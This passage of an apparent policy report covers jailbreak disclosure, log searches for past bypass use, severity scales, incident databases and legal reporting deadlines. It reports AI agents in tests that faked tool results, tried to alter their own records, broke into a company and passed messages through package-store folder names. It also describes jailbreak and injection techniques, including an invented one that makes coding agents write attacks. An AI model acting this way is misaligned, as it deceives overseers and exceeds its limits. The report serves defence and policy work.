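Anthropic began reviewing its test records in July 2026 because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. When such news spreads slowly, more evidence is lost, because operators that haven't heard of a bypass keep deleting old logs.

### How news of a bypass reaches other operators

Researchers who find ordinary software flaws have long followed a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, give it a limited time to repair the flaw, and then publish. If a flaw affects several companies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, can pass the report to all of them.

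Someone who finds a jailbreak has few ways to report it. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for doing so. Both run bug bounties that pay researchers for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can't publish without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

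Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in organisations that study or test AI safety, so they have an interest in better terms for researchers. But the bounty rules they quote are restrictive, and it isn't clear that a researcher bound by them could warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If that developer keeps logs for 30 days, it loses another month of evidence for each month it goes without a warning.

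After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions and covers only Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

Developers also share findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that the industry body's members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. According to its *Progress Update*, the Forum also wants to share material too sensitive to publish. Companies outside the Forum, such as a start-up that runs a freely downloadable model or a bank that deploys an agent, would still depend on their suppliers or on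 public notices.

One such notice is VU#667211, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). CERT/CC notified the first companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, which gave the first companies 50 days' warning and X 17. If operators keep logs for 30 days, a company that preserved its logs on 6 March could have searched back to 4 February, while one that first heard of the jailbreaks from the public notice could have searched back only to 26 March.

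The notice also shows how little CERT/CC can make companies disclose. It reports that various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but six of the seven vendors it lists gave no statement. The seventh, DeepSeek, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak in one place and as affected in another. Readers can't tell from the notice whether any of these companies had searched for earlier use of the jailbreaks.

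In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. It could get a finding to several developers at once, but they would still decide whether to respond.

### What an operator needs in a notice

A search team needs more detail than a customer who only wants to know whether a product is safe. VU#667211 supplies some of it:

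| What the search team needs | What VU#667211 provides |
|---|---|
| Affected models and versions | Names of eight services, without model versions |
| Earliest date the bypass could have worked | Nothing |
| How the technique works | A general description of each jailbreak |
| Exact wording, accounts or addresses to search for | Nothing |
| Signs that an attempt succeeded | Broad topics, such as weapons and malware |
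| Who else knew, and when | Dates on which CERT/CC told each vendor |

An operator could give the general descriptions to a language model and have it read old conversations for matches. The operator couldn't search for exact strings, although such a search might have worked well here because each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every service.

CERT/CC had good reason to leave out the prompt's wording. Anyone who read it could have used it on a service that hadn't yet been repaired, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could collect dangerous information before a repair. Publishing the prompt would also have filled later logs with harmless matches.

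The obvious compromise is to write two notices, a general one for the public and a detailed one for operators that have agreed to keep it private. The detailed notice should include several variants of the bypass, some harmless requests that look similar, and the date the finder first got the bypass to work. Someone else may have found it earlier, so that date is only the latest its use could have begun.

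The finder could publish a hash of the exact prompt for operators outside the trusted group. An operator could then hash its stored prompts and look for a match without being told the wording. This would find only unchanged copies, and the prompt would have to be too long for attackers to guess.

### Rating the severity of a bypass

An operator also has to decide how much effort to put into a search. CERT/CC described the two jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could still exploit them.

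Two proposals in 2026 tried to make such ratings more consistent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate them on four axes. Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It also scores jailbreaks on four axes, and the scores add up to a provisional level.

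In an invented example, a researcher privately reports that a certain kind of text in a project's files makes coding agents treat every later request as approved security testing. In long sessions, the agents write working attacks for several types of known flaw. The trick fails in ordinary chat. A beginner could use it within an hour, but as far as anyone knows, only the researcher has it.

| | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
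|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain: moderate, since experts could already write these attacks, only more slowly | Unlocks: moderate |
| Range of uses | Breadth: fairly high, since it works on several types of flaw | Universality: many prompts within one field |
| Type of session | No separate axis | Depth: highest, since it works in long agent tasks |
| Effort and skill | Ease of weaponisation: high | Partly covered by diffusion |
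| Who can get it | Discoverability: low | Diffusion: low so far |

This bypass would probably rate about CJS-2 on Anthropic's scale, near the middle. Reviewers could raise the level, for example if the developer couldn't fix the weakness quickly, but they couldn't lower it. CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a number, so an official who cared most about agents could treat the bypass as urgent, while another could point out that only one person has it.

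Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but object in general to developers grading their own weaknesses, since a low grade makes a company look better. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level doesn't fully solve this, because whoever sets the four scores can set them low from the start. CNAS would have the government do the grading, though officials can also misjudge how serious a technique is.

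The industry is still working on a common standard. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system, modelled on the CVSS scores that security teams use for software flaws.

These proposals mainly help people decide what to do next, such as repair the model or restrict access. An operator searching old logs should adjust the rating in two ways.

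If somebody posts a bypass online tomorrow, its discoverability rating will go up, but the number of people who used it last month won't change. If the rating is low, the operator will probably find few past users, but those few may still have been dangerous, since anyone who found the bypass alone was probably skilled.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of the rating. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. An operator searching old sessions should therefore measure capability gain against the tools attackers had on the day of each session. Otherwise it could dismiss a case that was dangerous when it happened.

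Operators can then use the adjusted rating to decide how much to spend. In the two-stage search described earlier, loosening the filter found 24 more true cases among 60 million sessions. It required an extra $96,000 of computing and about 800 hours of reading. That is $4,000 and 33 hours per extra case, or about $6,000 in total if staff time costs $60 an hour.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four and the operator would pay $500 to find one more case at CJS-1, it should pay up to $2,000 at CJS-2, $8,000 at CJS-3 and $32,000 at CJS-4, so the looser filter is worthwhile only at CJS-3 and above. Running the language model on every session would find about three more cases than the looser filter, at more than $360,000 each. Even at CJS-4, the operator would do better to build a second detector that works in a different way.

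### What incident databases contain

An operator that has just heard of a bypass can also check whether anyone has recorded something similar. Three collections are especially relevant, and they differ in how their entries are gathered.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Editors review them and group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Most of the reports are news articles, though editors also accept other public documents.

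The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. Software scans news coverage, groups articles about the same event, and labels the type of harm and the people affected. Nearly all of the monitor's entries are therefore based on press reports.

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, takes a third approach. Organisations submit incidents confidentially, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with participants. The submissions can include events that never reached the press, but outsiders can't count or check them.

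The number of entries is a poor guide to how often incidents happen. A press-based database will grow if journalists become more interested in AI, even if the systems get no worse. It also can't include an incident before somebody discloses it. No database could have included Anthropic's account of its January 2026 incident until September.

The OECD entry *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* is typical of those based on press reports. It covers a July 2025 test by researchers at the security company NeuralTrust, and its sources are five articles published between 14 and 16 July.

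| Question for an investigator | Answer in the entry |
|---|---|
| Who found the bypass? | NeuralTrust |
| Which model did it affect? | Grok-4, with no exact version or configuration |
| When did they find it? | Within two days of the model's launch |
| What kind of technique was it? | A combination of two named jailbreak methods |
| What wording should a search look for? | No answer |
| Had anyone else used it? | No answer |
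| Who suffered harm? | Only broad groups, such as "business" and "general public" |
| Did xAI search its logs or fix the problem? | No answer |
| Why did the safeguards fail? | Only that the attack bypassed the safety filters |

The date may be the entry's most useful detail for a search, because log matches from before 14 July are unlikely to come from people who had read about the technique in the press.

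Its severity label is less reliable. The monitor's software classified the event as an incident, which by the OECD's definition means that harm occurred. The software's explanation refers to "potential" injury and then concludes that the jailbreak demonstrated "realized harm", but the only use described is the researchers' own test. A count of incidents in the monitor would therefore include this test alongside cases in which people were hurt.

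### Fields for reports about agents

Press articles rarely include what an investigator would need to understand an agent. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, propose a list of fields for reports about attacks on agents, based on input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The list has 17 fields in three groups:

| Group | Proposed fields |
|---|---|
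| The agent and its path | Message histories; reasoning tokens; origin and version of outside data; everything the agent read and wrote; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy it actually had |
| Its capabilities | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools it used, with arguments and responses; actions on the operating system; identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
| Its components | Planned arrangement of agents; actual arrangement; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

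Several fields come in pairs, one for what the designers intended and one for what happened. For example, an agent might officially need human approval for each purchase, but its user had switched the approvals off. If the report described only the design, investigators would blame the wrong safeguard.

Ezell and colleagues had already proposed records for agent incidents, but focused on incidents without an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues add fields that help trace an attacker, including changes to the agent's memory and the chain of delegation. A record of that chain would help with the OpenClaw transcripts discussed earlier, in which a parent agent's instructions to a subagent are labeled "user".

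The proposal is still preliminary, because the experts drew up the list from their knowledge of the field and didn't test it on real incidents. The OpenAI intrusion suggests that a field for messages between agents could be hard to fill in correctly. The agents communicated through folder names in a package store, so investigators who looked only at the intended channels would have left the field empty.

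Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that reports can cause harm. Because the law requires a system's owner to report incidents, an attacker could break in hoping that the report will reveal trade secrets. The team therefore separates the evidence an organisation keeps from the part it discloses. For example, investigators may need to know which authentication token an agent used, but a report that contained a working token could let somebody else in.

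To protect privacy, the team recommends that reports use standard categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain several incidents. This would suit a regulator that wants statistics, but it would be little help to an operator searching for a new bypass, because a new technique may fit no existing category and the useful details are usually in the description. Regulators and operators probably need separate reports.

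### When the legal deadlines start

Sharing a technique with other operators doesn't fulfil a legal duty to report an incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates ongoing sharing of safety information from formally notifying a government body.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most computationally demanding models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, effective 1 January 2027. Under both laws, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when it happened.

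In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. They generally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. They must report sooner if they have established that the system probably caused the incident.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office under separate rules, and many follow a voluntary code of practice. The code sets the same deadlines for those types of harm and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The time is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

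A search of old logs makes it hard to say when the developer "learned" of something. Suppose the hypothetical operator's search flags a session on day 124, a reviewer confirms it on day 150, and the event itself took place on day 95. If the event met each law's definition, the deadlines would be:

| Rule | Limit | Deadline counted from the flag | Deadline counted from confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
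| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Day 127 | Day 153 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Day 129 | Day 155 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Day 139 | Day 165 |
| EU Article 73, most incidents | 15 days | Day 139 | Day 165 |

Day 95 doesn't change any of these dates. Counting from the flag would make little sense when 83% of the flagged sessions are innocent. But an operator that left an obviously serious case at the bottom of a six-week queue would have trouble arguing that it had only just found out. Reviewers should therefore read the most alarming flags first and record when they opened each one. They also shouldn't delay a report until they know why the model acted, because the EU rules allow an incomplete first report.

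Article 73 also bars a provider from changing the system in a way that could interfere with a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. An operator that wants to block a bypass immediately should therefore keep a copy of the old model, settings and safeguards.

Most past uses of a bypass would not trigger these reporting deadlines. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A jailbreak that helped someone steal one company's customer list would fall far below that threshold.

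Article 73 has a lower threshold, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it too depends on harm. An attacker could take control of an agent without triggering the duty to report if no serious harm followed. They say the duty applies from 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. It is unclear how much effect the duty can have before then, because the postponed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

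Data protection law will affect many operators sooner. Under the GDPR, an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty could apply if an agent emails out a file of customer records, even though the incident is far from catastrophic.

### Whether testing counts

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and the laws treat testing differently. SB 53's fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if there is no physical harm. The law excludes evaluations designed to produce that behaviour, but not testing in general.

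Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises measured hacking, so the exclusion would not obviously apply if a model had deceived the company during one. The known facts still don't fit the category well, because Claude mainly misjudged or exceeded the limits of its task. OpenAI's agents come closer, since some faked tool results and tried to alter their own records. It is debatable whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge.

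The EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic might rely on this exclusion for the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That argument is weaker for the July incident because Mythos 5 was already in service. It is also unclear whether a test meant to run in a sealed environment counts as real-world testing if it reached real companies.

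### Do reporting duties discourage operators from looking?

If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason to avoid looking for incidents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help people sue them for negligence. They suspect that this partly explains why some companies don't respond to jailbreak reports, though outsiders couldn't distinguish it from poor organisation. Pustozerova and colleagues give an example from another field, where fears about exposing trade secrets led to under-reporting on biological weapons.

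In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and METR then scanned its own evaluations. There is little reason to think Anthropic would have found any of its four incidents that summer without that disclosure.

This is good evidence that one company's disclosure can lead others to investigate, but weaker evidence about legal duties. OpenAI had just learned that its models had broken into a company that had already disclosed the breach, so staying silent would have been hard. The record also omits any company that heard the news and decided not to search, because it would have had nothing to announce.

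OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's investigations as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. For past incidents, the most useful standard would probably require developers to check their records whenever a peer discloses a relevant bypass, and to state which records they checked. Developers would then gain much less by staying ignorant of past incidents.

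Lawmakers could also reduce the risks of reporting honestly. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where some reports are mandatory, investigators remove identifying details, and a "just culture" protects people who report from punishment for honest mistakes. AI companies are harder to anonymise than pilots because there are few of them and a description of the model may identify its developer. A regulator could still be more lenient with a company that searched for past incidents and reported them promptly than with one that waited for a victim to discover them.
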